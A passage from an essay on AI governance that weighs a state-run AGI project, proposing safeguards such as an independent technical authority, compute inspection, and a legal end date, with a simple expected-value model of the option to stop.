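The case against a single national project seems stronger, because other measures could provide much of the same safety benefit. A law that set the same limits for every American company could also end the domestic race and allow a pause, while keeping the government as an outside regulator. The argument for a state project is stronger on protection against theft, because a law can require security but can't provide it. Even so, a government could offer its security expertise to private laboratories.

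### Safeguards and the option to abandon the goal

If a government did build AGI, it could borrow several safeguards from earlier programmes. A technical authority with its own budget could hold the power to stop training, as in the Navy's SUBSAFE system. Selected legislators could receive every hazard report, including the classified ones. The project could fund more than one approach, so that rejecting an unsafe system would not end the programme. Operation Warp Speed had this advantage with its six vaccines.

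A state AI project could disclose its pace while keeping its designs secret. Fudenberg and Koh propose putting outside evaluators inside companies, and a state project could similarly accept foreign inspectors, perhaps by letting them measure how much computing power it uses without seeing its code. Governments have allowed inspectors into nuclear sites, but chips are easier to hide than reactors, and no state has yet accepted such an arrangement for AI.

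The project would also need a standing option to abandon its goal. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to a country if its scientists can align it, −50 if they cannot and the state builds it anyway, and 0 if the state gives up. With a 60% chance that alignment succeeds, a project that cannot stop is worth:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14

If the project always stops when the evidence is bad, it is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The option to stop therefore turns a project a government should reject into one it might reasonably start.

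However, the project's value depends on whether leaders would use the option to stop. If *q* is the chance that they stop after bad evidence, the project is worth 6 − 20(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above 70%. The calculation also assumes that the bad evidence arrives before the disaster, which nobody can guarantee while researchers have no agreed test for alignment.

History suggests that 70% would be hard to reach. The Manhattan Project carried on after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb, and Britain stayed in Concorde partly because its ministers had signed a treaty with no withdrawal clause. Each programme would continue unless someone took the political risk of stopping it.

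A government could reverse that default by giving the project a legal end date, after which it would need a new vote to continue. Legislators would vote only after the independent technical authority had published its view on whether the safety conditions were met. Staff contracts, supplier agreements and any treaty with partner countries would need exit terms agreed at the start, while the project is still easy to cancel. The main drawback is that a rival might wait for the end date and hope the project lapses, so the law would work better alongside an agreement binding the rival to a similar review.
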